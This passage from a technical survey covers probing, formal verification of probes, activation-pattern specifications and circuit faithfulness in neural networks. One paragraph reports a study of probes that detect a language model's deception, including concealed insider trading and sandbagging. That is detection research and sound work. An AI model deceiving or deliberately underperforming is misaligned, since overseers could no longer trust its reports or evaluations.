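In the example network, x1 and x2 together explain 8/9 of the variance in the activations. In a large network, even two perfectly represented properties may not explain a share close to 1, because they can explain variation along at most two independent directions. The maximum is the share of variance in the first two principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. Dividing the explained share by this maximum makes different networks easier to compare.

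**Spectral concentration** measures how close these leading directions are to being linear functions of the properties. It weights each direction equally, regardless of its variance.

**Transfer** means training the probe on one kind of data and testing it on another, such as the same scenes drawn in a different style.

Low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen properties, but high scores do not prove one.

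Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the diagnostics on a case where they knew the right answer. They passed two random numbers through 256 fixed random waves and then through a small ReLU network. They left some networks with random weights and trained others so that a linear readout could recover the two numbers. With about 100 output features, the random networks already matched the trained ones on forward R² (the ordinary probe score), with values close to 1, but the random networks' reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. The transfer test was less reliable, since very wide random networks nearly passed it.

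The trained networks also differed from one another. With 1,024 features, forward R² was 1.000 with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but reverse R² was 0.99 with it and 0.78 without it. Kutluozen and colleagues explain that reading a property from a direction with little variance takes large readout weights. Weight decay penalizes those weights, so training moves the property into the dominant directions. Two networks can therefore decode a property equally well but organize their activations differently because of one training setting.

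### Results for vision transformers

Pretrained image models fell between the two extremes. Kutluozen and colleagues generated 10,000 simple scenes in each of two drawing styles, using the same kinds of people and animals, and probed for the figures' positions. DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, had a forward R² of 0.88. A copy with random weights reached 0.33, or 0.66 with a better-tuned probe. The reverse scores were much lower, at 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random copy, but the relative gap between them was larger. In one of the two styles, the trained model reached 35% of its ceiling and the random copy 5%.

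The probes partly transferred from one style to the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random copy. Training evidently produced directions that track position in both styles.

All six transformers in the study had a higher reverse R² on these scenes than their random copies. Within the DINOv3 family, probes decoded positions more accurately from larger models, but positions explained less of those models' variance. Between the smallest and largest models, forward R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169, a decline that probe scores alone would not show. On photographs of celebrities, two trained models reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings, compared with 7% to 11% for random copies.

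The pattern did not hold on two standard benchmarks, where probes decoded the properties better from the trained models than from their random copies, but the trained models had a lower reverse R². Some comparisons also changed direction when the researchers encoded the properties differently. The diagnostics give too low a score to a property that the network represents along a curve or in directions with little variance. Rescaling made x2 dominant in the example network but seems to matter less here, since standardizing every feature hardly changed the results for DINOv3.

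### Probes that learn something else

A probe that seems to decode a property may have found a different one. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed this with probes trained without any images of the object they were supposed to detect. For example, they trained an ordinary probe to detect horses and collected images without horses that it wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained a second probe with these images as its positive examples. The second probe should do badly on a test with real horses if ordinary probes respond only to horses.

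Across the 148 objects, the second probes reached 74% accuracy and ordinary probes 81%. The two probes for each object also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often occur together, had a similarity of 0.44. Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy therefore seems to come from things that tend to accompany the object, such as its usual surroundings.

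Such shortcuts become a problem when the data changes. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B using role-play scenarios in which the model was sometimes deceptive, then applied it to other kinds of deception. Its AUC was 0.706 on reports that might conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). A probe trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.869 using only 100 directions taken from the role-play data. The information was therefore available, but the original probe relied on the wrong directions.

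Yoo and Skapars tried to find better directions without using the new data. They had a language model read examples for each direction and judge whether the direction described deception in general or some surface feature of the role-plays. Keeping only the most general directions raised the AUC to 0.881 for insider trading but only to 0.662 for sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars did not remove any directions from Llama while it was running, so the experiment does not show whether Llama uses them when it deceives.

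Probes built from interpretable features have not solved the problem either. Kantamneni and colleagues built probes on features from sparse autoencoders, which represent activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. On eight datasets with altered inputs, such as text in another language, these probes often did worse than ordinary linear ones. One probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature for materials related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the probe's most relevant feature improved its AUC on the altered data by 0.024.

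### Checking a probe with a solver

If the probe and the concept both have exact formulas, a solver can search for inputs outside the samples that the probe misclassifies. In the example network, the probe "h1 below 0.1" could be used to detect the concept "x1 above 0.7". If every training and test example has x1 at most 0.4 or at least 0.8, the probe classifies them all correctly, because h1 is at least 0.2 in the first group and 0 in the second.

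There are two ways for the probe to be wrong, and each needs its own query, added to the encoding of the network:

```
false alarm:  h1 < 0.1   and  x1 ≤ 0.7
miss:         h1 ≥ 0.1   and  x1 > 0.7
```

The false-alarm query is satisfiable, since at x1 = 0.6, h1 is 0 and the probe wrongly outputs "yes". The query for a miss is unsatisfiable, because h1 is 0 whenever x1 is above 0.7. This result proves that the probe's "no" is correct over the whole domain, even though its "yes" is unreliable. No test on samples could establish this, and the perfect test score did not show that the two answers differ in reliability.

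Whether the counterexample matters depends on how the network will be used. If x1 never falls between 0.4 and 0.8 in practice, the probe works, and restricting the domain to the values that do occur makes both queries unsatisfiable.

### Proving that information is missing

A probe that fails leaves open whether another one would succeed. With two copies of the network in one query, a solver can rule out all probes at once. The query gives the copies the inputs x and x′ and requires

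```
h1 = h1′  and  h2 = h2′  and  x1 > 0.7  and  x1′ ≤ 0.7
```

This is satisfiable with the inputs (0.8, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.5). Both produce the hidden values (0, 0.5), but only the first has the property. Any probe on this layer, linear or not, must give the same output for both, so it is wrong on one of them. The witness doesn't show how often a probe is wrong. If the inputs are evenly spread, even the best probe is wrong for 20% of them, because it cannot separate values of x1 between 0.5 and 0.7 from higher ones.

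For the concept "x1 above 0.3", the corresponding query is unsatisfiable. The hidden layer therefore determines the answer for every input, and the probe "h1 below 0.4" always gives the correct answer. In a larger network, an unsatisfiable query would guarantee only that some function of the activations gives the answer, and that function might be too complicated for a linear probe.

Searching for two prompts that differ in some property but produce the same hidden state is of limited use for language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformers with smooth activation functions, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. The paper also reports billions of comparisons of hidden states in six language models, none of which found a match. The query would thus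 be unsatisfiable for any property of the prompt, including those that no practical probe could decode. The proof does not cover ReLU networks, where inactive units can erase differences between inputs, or models whose numbers have been rounded to save memory. For ReLU networks the difficulty is computational, since *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that deciding whether even a single layer always maps different inputs to different outputs is coNP-complete, as hard as proving a SAT formula unsatisfiable.

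A more useful query would test for nearly identical states. In the example network, it could specify one input with x1 at least 0.35 and another with x1 at most 0.25, whose hidden values differ by no more than 0.1. This query is unsatisfiable because h1 is at most 0.3 for the first input and at least 0.5 for the second. The gap between 0.25 and 0.35 is necessary because inputs just on either side of a threshold always have similar hidden values. If the query were satisfiable, a probe could tell the two inputs apart only by reacting to very small differences in the hidden values.

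A query over two copies of the network can also show that a decodable property has no effect on the decision. The earlier query about x2 as a protected feature was satisfiable, but it becomes unsatisfiable if x1 must be at least 0.3, because the network classifies every such input as positive. For these inputs, x2 is perfectly decodable but provably never changes the class. It still changes the score by up to 0.1, so a claim that a network "uses" a property has to specify which output it refers to. Finding the components that produce the output is a separate task that requires tests on circuits.

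### Concepts without a formula

All these queries require the concept to be written as a formula over the inputs. "x1 above 0.7" is already such a formula, but nobody has one for "dog" or "deception". Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) make the same point about stop signs in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that if someone could write down what all stop signs have in common, nobody would need to train a network to recognize them.

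They solve this by using a second trained network in place of the formula. The claim becomes "if the second network detects a stop sign, the driving network slows down", which a verifier such as Marabou can check. They recommend training the second network on different data so that the two networks are less likely to make the same mistakes.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues came closer to including a probe in a query in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019). They studied an Audi network that plans a car's path from camera images, and trained a classifier on its late hidden layers to recognize roads that bend to the right. They then proved that when the classifier labels a road as bending right, the network never outputs a path to the far left. They could not prove that it never outputs a path straight ahead. For other properties, such as traffic in the next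 lane, the classifier did hardly better than chance, possibly because the network had already discarded information unnecessary for planning the path.

The proof covers only activations within the range seen in the training data, so the car would need a monitor to warn when activations fall outside that range. The proof also assumes that the classifier recognizes every right-hand bend. If it misses some, the proof doesn't cover those images, and Cheng and colleagues concede that only a statistical guarantee remains. The probes that detected horses without ever being exposed to one give good reason to doubt this assumption.

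Another approach takes concepts from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, used captions to find directions in CLIP for concepts such as "wheels" and "ears", and fitted a linear map from an image classifier's activations to CLIP's. A solver could then look for activations that the classifier labels "truck" although "ears" is stronger than "wheels". Each query took at most a few seconds because it involved only the classifier's last layer. The desired properties held only in small regions, and the map was imperfect. In one case, CLIP recognized a plane in an image, but the activations mapped from the classifier were classified as a ship.

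In all three studies, the concept detector is part of the specification, so the proofs assume it is accurate. No published study appears to have used a verifier to check whether a probe matches a formally defined concept throughout a domain, or a two-copy query to show that a layer lacks some information. Existing tools could probably do both for small networks. The ACAS Xu networks would be a natural place to start because a threshold on an aircraft's speed is already a formula.

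### "Verified" neuron concepts

Some recent work uses the word "verified" for a check on samples. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) assign descriptions to individual units in image classifiers. They collect the images that activate a unit most strongly, group similar ones together and use CLIP to suggest a concept for each group. An image generator then produces new pictures of each concept. The "activation rate" is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. For one unit, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" had a rate of 0.26, so they kept the first description and rejected the second.

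This test is useful because the pictures are new and a wrong description can fail. On a standard image classifier, the average rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Part of this lead comes from discarding descriptions with below-average rates and recalculating the average. Without that step, the rate was 73%. The test also depends on how closely the generator's pictures resemble the classifier's usual images, and the average fell to 75% for a network trained on satellite photographs.

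A high activation rate shows that pictures of the concept usually activate the unit, but not that other pictures leave it inactive. The probe "h1 below 0.1" would score perfectly on such a test, since it outputs "yes" for every x1 above 0.7. The test would never include x1 = 0.6, where the probe is wrong. No solver can check for such false alarms with image concepts, because the query would need a formula describing every picture that does not show the concept.

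Ji and colleagues also switched off individual units to see how the classifier's accuracy changed. One unit responded mainly to cats' eyes, and switching it off reduced accuracy mostly for cats and related animals. This drop is evidence that the network uses the unit, which the activation rate alone could not provide.

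## Conditions on hidden units that guarantee a decision

Claims that mention only hidden units and the network's decision need no formula for a concept, so a solver can check them. They use an activation pattern, which specifies that certain hidden units are on or off and leaves the rest open. The claim is that

for every x in D: if x produces the pattern, then f(x) = c

### A pattern in the example network

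For the input (0.9, 0.6), h1 is off and h2 is on. To test whether this pattern guarantees the positive class, a solver looks for an input with h1 off, h2 on and y ≤ 0. With h1 off, y is always at least 0.5, so the query is unsatisfiable. This bound holds whether h2 is on or off, so the condition on h2 can be dropped. The condition on h1 is necessary, because without it the solver finds (0, 0.6), where h2 is on and y is −0.44. "h1 off" is therefore a minimal pattern for the positive class.

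The pattern covers every input with x1 ≥ 0.5, which is half the domain. A proof for all inputs within 0.05 of (0.9, 0.6) would cover 1% of the domain. In this simple network, a radius of 0.6 would also be safe and would cover more than the pattern does, but such large safe radii are unusual in image networks. The pattern doesn't cover the positive inputs with x1 below 0.5, which are about a third of all positive inputs.

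No on/off pattern of the hidden units guarantees the negative class. Every negative input has h1 on, but so do some positive inputs, both with h2 on and with h2 off, such as (0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0.6). A threshold on h1 does guarantee the negative class, because if h1 is at least 0.6, y is at most 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.

### Inferring patterns from activations

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) proposed such patterns in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* as a way to obtain specifications for networks that have none. One of their algorithms records the state of every hidden unit for a single input. It then frees the units from these states one layer at a time, starting with the last layer, until the solver finds a counterexample. It restores the layer it just freed and tries to free that layer's units one by one, much as the deletion algorithm does with input features.

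The resulting pattern fixes every unit in the earlier layers, so the matching inputs form a single region bounded by linear inequalities. These regions can be tiny. For an MNIST network with ten layers of ten units, 22 such patterns each matched between 1 and 3,904 of the 60,000 training images.

Patterns within a single layer usually cover more inputs, because they can combine many such regions. To find them, Gopinath and colleagues recorded the layer's on/off states for many inputs and trained a decision tree to predict the network's output from those states. Each path through the tree gives a candidate pattern, which a solver can check. For one ACAS Xu network, a pattern in the fifth of six hidden layers matched about 109,000 of 384,221 inputs. Gopinath and colleagues proved within five minutes that a stricter version, constraining 48 of the layer's 50 units, guarantees the advice "clear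 of conflict".

This result can also speed up other proofs. One can show that all inputs in a region get this advice by showing that they all produce the pattern, which involves only the first five layers. For one region, this cut the total time from 31 minutes to 7.

In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) present a newer version of the tool that also allows thresholds. They consider the method close to probing because the decision tree learns from labelled activations. However, the label can be the network's own output, so a solver can check the rule.

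One rule for the digit 5 took 15 seconds to prove. The proof covers only pixels and activations within the ranges seen in training images that match the rule. The rule uses the network's last layer, which has one unit for each digit, so it explains little about how the network recognizes a 5. A rule for the digit 2, in the preceding layer of 32 units, was harder to prove. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three.

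Rules that nobody has proved can fail on new data. Gopinath and colleagues also looked for patterns in CLIP that indicate when it will confuse cars and trucks. One of the resulting rules was right for every training image it matched, but for only 36% of the test images it matched.

### Patterns as specifications

Verifiers usually prove that a decision is stable within some radius of a known image. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) points out that such proofs cover almost no new images. Any two MNIST images of the same digit differ by much more than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. The regions around the training images contained none of the test images.

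Geng and colleagues instead built one pattern for each digit, using a network with four layers of 256 units. A unit is part of the pattern if it is on for at least 99% of the training images of that digit, or off for at least 99%. For the digit 1, Marabou proved that the network classifies every image matching the pattern as a 1, however far it is from the training images. The pattern matched 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%) and no test images of other digits. They also proved that no image can match the patterns of two different digits.

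The 99% threshold is a compromise. If a unit must have the same state on all training images, fewer units qualify and the pattern matches 1,124 of the test images, but the guarantee fails. With a 90% threshold, more units qualify and the pattern matches only 126 test images.

The results for CIFAR-10 were weaker. The proofs covered only inputs that matched the pattern and lay within a fixed radius of a given image. With a radius of 0.12, proofs succeeded for three of seven images, and each ruled out only one rival class.

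### Minimal patterns

These patterns contain many unnecessary conditions. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, remove them by freeing one unit at a time and asking Marabou whether the guarantee still holds. They also tried two faster methods. One frees random groups of units. The other uses adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that the network misclassifies, and keeps the units whose states in these examples differ from the pattern. For the digit 0, the results were:

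| Method | Units in the pattern | Queries | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 751 | 1 | 72% |
| One unit at a time | 480 | 751 | 99% |
| Random groups | 532 | 33 | 93% |
| Adversarial examples | 618 | 15 | 81% |

For a smaller network that diagnoses breast cancer, the pattern for one class shrank from 102 units to 31, and its coverage of test cases rose from 81% to 95%.

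Geng and colleagues also estimated how much of the input space the patterns cover. They started from a central training example and extended a box in each direction until it left the region. By this rough measure, the minimal pattern for the digit 0 covers about 10⁸ times the volume of the original pattern. For one type of head-on encounter in ACAS Xu, they found that proofs around three reference points covered 4% of the "weak left" region, a pattern learned from the whole region covered 26%, and a minimal pattern covered 32%.

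Some of the remaining units may still be unnecessary, because the algorithm keeps a unit whenever its query takes more than five minutes. Timeouts also made some pixel explanations too large. The patterns for VGG-19 are unproven, because the network is too large for Marabou. They rejected every adversarial example that Geng and colleagues generated, but other adversarial examples might still match them.

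### Using patterns to speed up explanations

Patterns can also make explanations of single decisions faster to compute. The method of Labbaf and colleagues describes a region of inputs with a guaranteed class, but the solver may have to consider both states of every hidden unit. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the number of cases by using the states that the units have for the input in question:

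1. Run the network on the input and record the state of every hidden unit.
2. Follow the gradient to a nearby input that the network assigns to another class.
3. Leave the units free whose states differ between the two inputs, and fix the others in their recorded states.
4. Have the solver prove that the original input cannot get another class. Whenever the solver has to choose a state for a free unit, it tries the recorded state first, working through the network layer by layer.
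5. Use Craig interpolation to generalise from the input to a region, and add the conditions under which the fixed units keep their states.

The added conditions make the explanation correct for the original network, because the simplified and original networks compute the same scores wherever those conditions hold. The guidance in step 4 affects only the order of the search, so it cannot make a proof wrong.

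In the example network, suppose the original input is (0.9, 0.6) and the input from the other class is (0.2, 0.6), which has a score of −0.04. Only h1 changes state between them, so the method leaves h1 free and fixes h2 as on. Interpolation can then produce the condition 2·x1 + 0.1·x2 > 0.5, and fixing h2 adds x2 > 0.

A plain gradient search from (0.9, 0.6) would never find (0.2, 0.6) because the gradient for x1 is 0 as long as h1 is off. A simpler variant fixes all units and needs no second input. With h1 off, y is always above 0, so the explanation contains only the conditions for the fixed units, x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 > 0.

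### Speed and generality

Kolárik and colleagues tested these variants on fully connected networks with 50 units in each hidden layer. The networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB had up to 14 layers, and those for two medical datasets (heart attack risk and obesity) had up to 8. The time limit for each explanation was 5 minutes for the medical datasets, 10 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 15 for GTSRB.

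The original method never finished on networks with more than four layers. Guiding the solver helped considerably, even without fixing any units. Fixing all units was fastest for the medical data and GTSRB, but it ran out of time on the deeper MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The combined method from the five steps above usually came first or second.

VeriX was much slower than the new variants on images, but slightly faster than all of them on the heart attack data, which has far fewer features. With 200 units per layer, VeriX failed on most of the image networks, though some of the new variants also ran out of time. Kolárik and colleagues could not run the faster VeriX+ on their full set of networks, so their results don't show how the new variants compare with it.

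In the comparisons on heart attack networks with up to four layers, explanations with all units fixed always covered everything covered by explanations with guidance alone, although one might expect fixed units to make explanations narrower. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that interpolation generalises more easily when the fixed units leave only simple linear conditions. They used an interpolation algorithm that stays close to the original input, which may have affected the result. In the example network, the cautious interpolant 2·x1 + 0.1·x2 ≥ 1.86 covers about 10% of the domain, while the explanation with both units fixed covers half.

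### Whether a pattern is an interpretation

The condition "h1 off" is easy to understand because h1 depends directly on x1, and the condition means that x1 is at least 0.5. Conditions on units deep inside an image network usually can't be restated so simply in terms of the input. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* describes the pattern for the digit 1 as a candidate for a "machine-checkable definition" of that digit. A solver can use this definition, but it consists of hundreds of conditions on hidden units, and the proof doesn't rule out matching images that look nothing like a 1. Even the minimal pattern for this digit has 491 units, and *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* leaves interpreting individual units to future work.

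A pattern also depends on how the network happens to compute its output. Suppose that h1 is replaced by two units, ReLU(x1) and g = ReLU(2·x1 − 1), and that the score is now

y = −0.5 + 2·ReLU(x1) − g + 0.1·h2

Every input in the domain gets the same score as before, but the condition that guarantees the positive class is now "g on" instead of "h1 off". Such a condition is correct for one implementation, and another network with identical behaviour may need a different one.

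*Verifying Explanations for Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis from the University of Waterloo, treats the activation pattern as an "explanation function" that lets verifiers cover a larger region. This helps with verification even if nobody understands the units, but people who want to know why a network made a decision need the pattern put into terms they understand.

One option is to translate the pattern back into input features. For an ACAS Xu pattern, Gopinath and colleagues fixed the distance and two angles at the values of one input and found that the speeds of the two aircraft then made no difference to the advice. Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid and previously unknown. It is easy to understand because, like a sufficient explanation, it is stated only in terms of input features.

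This is harder with images. Kolárik and colleagues produce explanations that can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX. They argue that these explanations are still interpretable, because software can quickly find, for example, a much darker version of a digit that the explanation covers. But such a picture shows only one of the inputs whose class is guaranteed, and the condition remains too long to read.

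Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, look for readable descriptions of the units instead. They select units that separate one class from the others, combine them into rules, and learn a formula over the input features that approximates when each unit is active. For text, they mask keywords and check whether the unit switches off. On four small benchmarks, the rules were short and agreed with the network on 90% to 93% of inputs. But the descriptions are learned from data and not proved, and Geng and colleagues consider it an open challenge to find a general method for translating units into input features. Concept labels for units have the same weakness, so translating a proved pattern into such labels can lose the guarantee.

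Another approach is to design networks whose internal features are easier to understand. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) applies sufficient explanations to networks that compare an input with learned examples, called prototypes. Each explanation is a set of internal features that guarantees the predicted class, and the paper argues that people can understand these features more easily than pixels. The guarantee holds even if people misunderstand the features, so it is not evidence that a person would interpret a prototype correctly.

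## Proving that a circuit does what the network does

An activation pattern can guarantee a decision without identifying the parts of the network that compute it, whereas a circuit identifies those parts. A proposed circuit is a claim that a few components produce a behaviour and that the rest of the network hardly matters for it. A solver can check this claim by comparing the circuit with the full network.

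### Circuit discovery by patching

Researchers isolate a circuit by patching, which means running the network while overwriting the activations outside the circuit with chosen values. Zero-patching sets these activations to 0, mean-patching sets them to their averages over a dataset, and other methods copy them from a run on a different input. If the output stays close to the original, the circuit is enough for that input. Circuit discovery algorithms typically start from the whole network and remove components as long as the output on some sample inputs hardly changes.

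*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists three common criteria for a circuit. It should be faithful, meaning that it reproduces the network's behaviour on the task; complete, meaning that it includes every component the network uses for the task; and as small as possible. According to the paper, a circuit with good average faithfulness can still fail on individual inputs.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found such failures in published circuits by looking for the inputs where the circuit and the model differ most. Two of the three circuits it examined did not behave like the full model even on ordinary inputs from their own tasks. One of these two was a well-known circuit for identifying which person named in a sentence is the indirect object.

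### A circuit that passes 121 tests

In the example network, h1 is responsible for every negative decision and h2 changes the score by at most 0.1. Someone might therefore propose h1 alone as the circuit. Zero-patching h2 gives it the score

y_C = 0.5 − h1

Suppose we test the circuit on a grid of 121 inputs, with x1 and x2 each going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The circuit and the network assign the same class to every input. They come closest to disagreeing at (0.2, 1), where the network's score is exactly 0, which counts as negative. This assumes exact arithmetic, since rounding errors on a computer can push that score slightly above 0.

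To search the whole domain, we add the circuit's equation to the encoding of the network, together with the condition

y > 0 and y_C ≤ 0

A solver finds the witness (0.22, 1), where the network's score is 0.04 and the circuit's is −0.06. The opposite query, "y ≤ 0 and y_C > 0", is unsatisfiable because y is never below y_C. The circuit can therefore miss positive decisions but never adds any.

The circuit and the network disagree on 2.5% of the domain, all of it where x1 is above 0.2 and at most 0.25. The grid has no points there. Random testing would probably have done better, but 121 random inputs would still miss the disagreement about 5% of the time.

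Whether the circuit is faithful also depends on the measure. The two scores differ by 0.1·x2, so they are provably within 0.1 of each other over the whole domain. The circuit is therefore faithful if the scores only need to be that close, but not if the decisions must be the same.

### Network and circuit in one query

Hadad and colleagues use a similar encoding to find circuits automatically. They join the full network to a copy restricted to the circuit, feed both the same input, and set the activations outside the circuit to constants. The verifier then has to prove that

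for every z in Z: |f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ

Here f_G is the full network, f_C is the patched circuit and δ is the tolerance. The domain Z consists of all inputs within a small radius of a few given images. A circuit that meets this condition is called input-robust. For classifiers, the experiments compare only the score of the correct class.

The search works like the deletion algorithm for input features, going through the components from the last layer to the first. Hadad and colleagues compared two versions, both with zero-patching. The sampled version tests the circuit only on a batch of three images, while the verified version has α,β-CROWN prove the condition for the whole region around them. They then checked the sampled circuits over the same region:

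| Dataset | Size of sampled circuits | Share that held over the region | Time | Size of verified circuits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

TaxiNet is the aircraft taxiing task from the VeriX experiments. The components were single units for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others. A filter is a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. The networks were small, with 72 filters for CIFAR-10 and 8 for TaxiNet.

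All the verified circuits held over the region, as they must, because the method removes a component only after a proof. The low figures for sampled circuits are more informative, but three images are a very weak test. Sampling that also included altered images might have narrowed the gap with much less computation than verification.

The results also depend on the measure. When Hadad and colleagues required the correct class on MNIST to keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits held. The sampled circuits had 5 units on average, compared with 12 for the verified ones.

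The sampled circuits mostly contained the right components but too few of them. For MNIST with a radius of 0.005, the sampled circuit was missing an average of 2.6 units that the verified circuit had, and included an average of 0.7 units that the verified circuit didn't. With a radius of 0.05, these averages were 16.1 and 0.1. No sampled circuit held at that larger radius, and the verified circuits included most of the network.

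### Varying the patched values

Zero is an arbitrary substitute for a component's activation. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, patching robustness, which covers every value that the components outside the circuit can take on inputs from a domain Z:

for every z in Z: |f_C(x, with the rest as on z) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ

The circuit's input x stays fixed. In the encoding, the full network runs on z, and extra connections copy the network's activations outside the circuit into the circuit's run on x.

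In the example network, zero-patching can hide the effect of h1. At (0.9, 0.6), h1 is already 0, so setting it to 0 changes nothing, and a circuit containing only h2 gets the network's exact score, 0.56. But h1 can be as high as 1 on other inputs. If the patched value can come from any input in the domain, the score can fall to −0.44, so the circuit fails for any tolerance below 1. The circuit containing only h1 does much better, because the score stays between 0.5 and 0.6 when h2 is patched the same way.

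Across the four datasets, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zero-patching were patching-robust, as were 33% to 63% of those found with mean-patching. The verified circuits were again robust by construction and took 176 to 5,409 seconds to find. They were about the same size as the others, and slightly smaller on MNIST.

For CIFAR-10, however, all three methods kept 64 to 66 of the 72 filters on average, partly because the tolerance was only 0.1. A proof about a circuit this large reveals little about which parts of the network matter. The percentages also exclude the 31% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the robustness check timed out.

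### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Researchers usually prefer small circuits because they expect them to be easier to understand. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a network with two yes-or-no inputs and six components. It combines the components with XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

```
v1 = x2
v2 = v3 = x1
v4 = v5 = x1 xor x2
v6 = x2 xor x2 = 0
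output = v1 xor v2 xor v3 xor v4 xor v5 xor v6
```

Components v2 and v3 cancel each other out, as do v4 and v5, so the output always equals x2. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its components also equals x2 for every input.

| Kind | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} |
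| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks it | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v1} |

The full set is only quasi-minimal, because removing v1 breaks it but removing v6 does not. Removing v2 or v3 alone from {v1, v2, v3} leaves an unwanted x1, but removing both leaves {v1}, which works. The set {v2, v4} computes x1 xor (x1 xor x2), which is x2, and neither component computes x2 alone. Hadad and colleagues use {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as their quasi-minimal example, but it is also locally minimal, since removing any one component breaks it.

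Weaker kinds of minimality take less computation to achieve. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit among a thousand components in about ten checks. Finding a locally minimal circuit can require repeated passes over the components, and the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of components.

### When one pass is enough

For input features, one pass of the deletion algorithm gives a subset-minimal explanation, because fixing more features can never undo a guarantee. But adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as adding v2 to {v1} does in the XOR network. A test of faithfulness is monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass over the components gives a subset-minimal circuit when the test is monotonic.

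They also give conditions that make a test monotonic. The test must require both input robustness and patching robustness, and the domain for the patched values must include the domain for the inputs. Also, if some activations can occur on one input and others on a second, a single input must produce them all. Adding a component to the circuit replaces its patched value with its value on the actual input, and under these conditions the earlier proof already covered that value.

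The hidden layer of the example network meets the last condition, since h1 depends only on x1 and h2 only on x2. Deep networks usually don't, because activations in later layers depend on those in earlier ones, and a mixture of activations from two inputs rarely matches those any single input produces. It is therefore much harder to guarantee that a circuit is subset-minimal than to prove that it is faithful.

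Monotonic tests also make it possible to look for the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a set of components that includes at least one from every faithful circuit. With a monotonic test, a set is blocking exactly when removing it from the full network makes the network fail the test, so one query can check each candidate. A smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets is then a smallest faithful circuit, just as a smallest sufficient explanation is a smallest hitting set of the contrastive explanations.

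The algorithm collects blocking sets of up to three components and computes a smallest hitting set, which contains at least one component from each. The size of this hitting set is a lower limit for every faithful circuit, so if the set itself passes the test, no smaller circuit exists. Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 MNIST images, using thousands of queries per image. Some of the circuits found in one pass matched the lower limit in size.

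In the XOR network, this method would give a wrong answer because the test isn't monotonic. Removing any one of v1 to v5 from the full network makes it unfaithful, so the algorithm would treat each of the five as a blocking set. It would give five as the size of the smallest circuit, although {v1} alone is faithful.

### Several correct circuits

The circuits {v1} and {v2, v4} have no component in common, but a solver can prove that each is faithful and subset-minimal. These proofs don't determine which circuit is the "real" mechanism. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) makes the same point about provable circuits in general, and adds that the methods still work only on small models.

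Trained networks have this problem too. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two models seemed to share much of their circuit when the researchers compared the ten top-ranked attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text). But many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. When they compared connections instead of heads, the overlap was sometimes close to chance.

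The choice of examples can change the circuit as well. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by running a discovery algorithm on many random subsets of the examples. They keep the components that almost always appear, exclude those that almost never do, and give no verdict on the others. Suppose each run omits each example with probability p, and a component is included in more than a share τ of all possible runs. Its inclusion then survives any combination of up to r added, deleted or replaced examples, where

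r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

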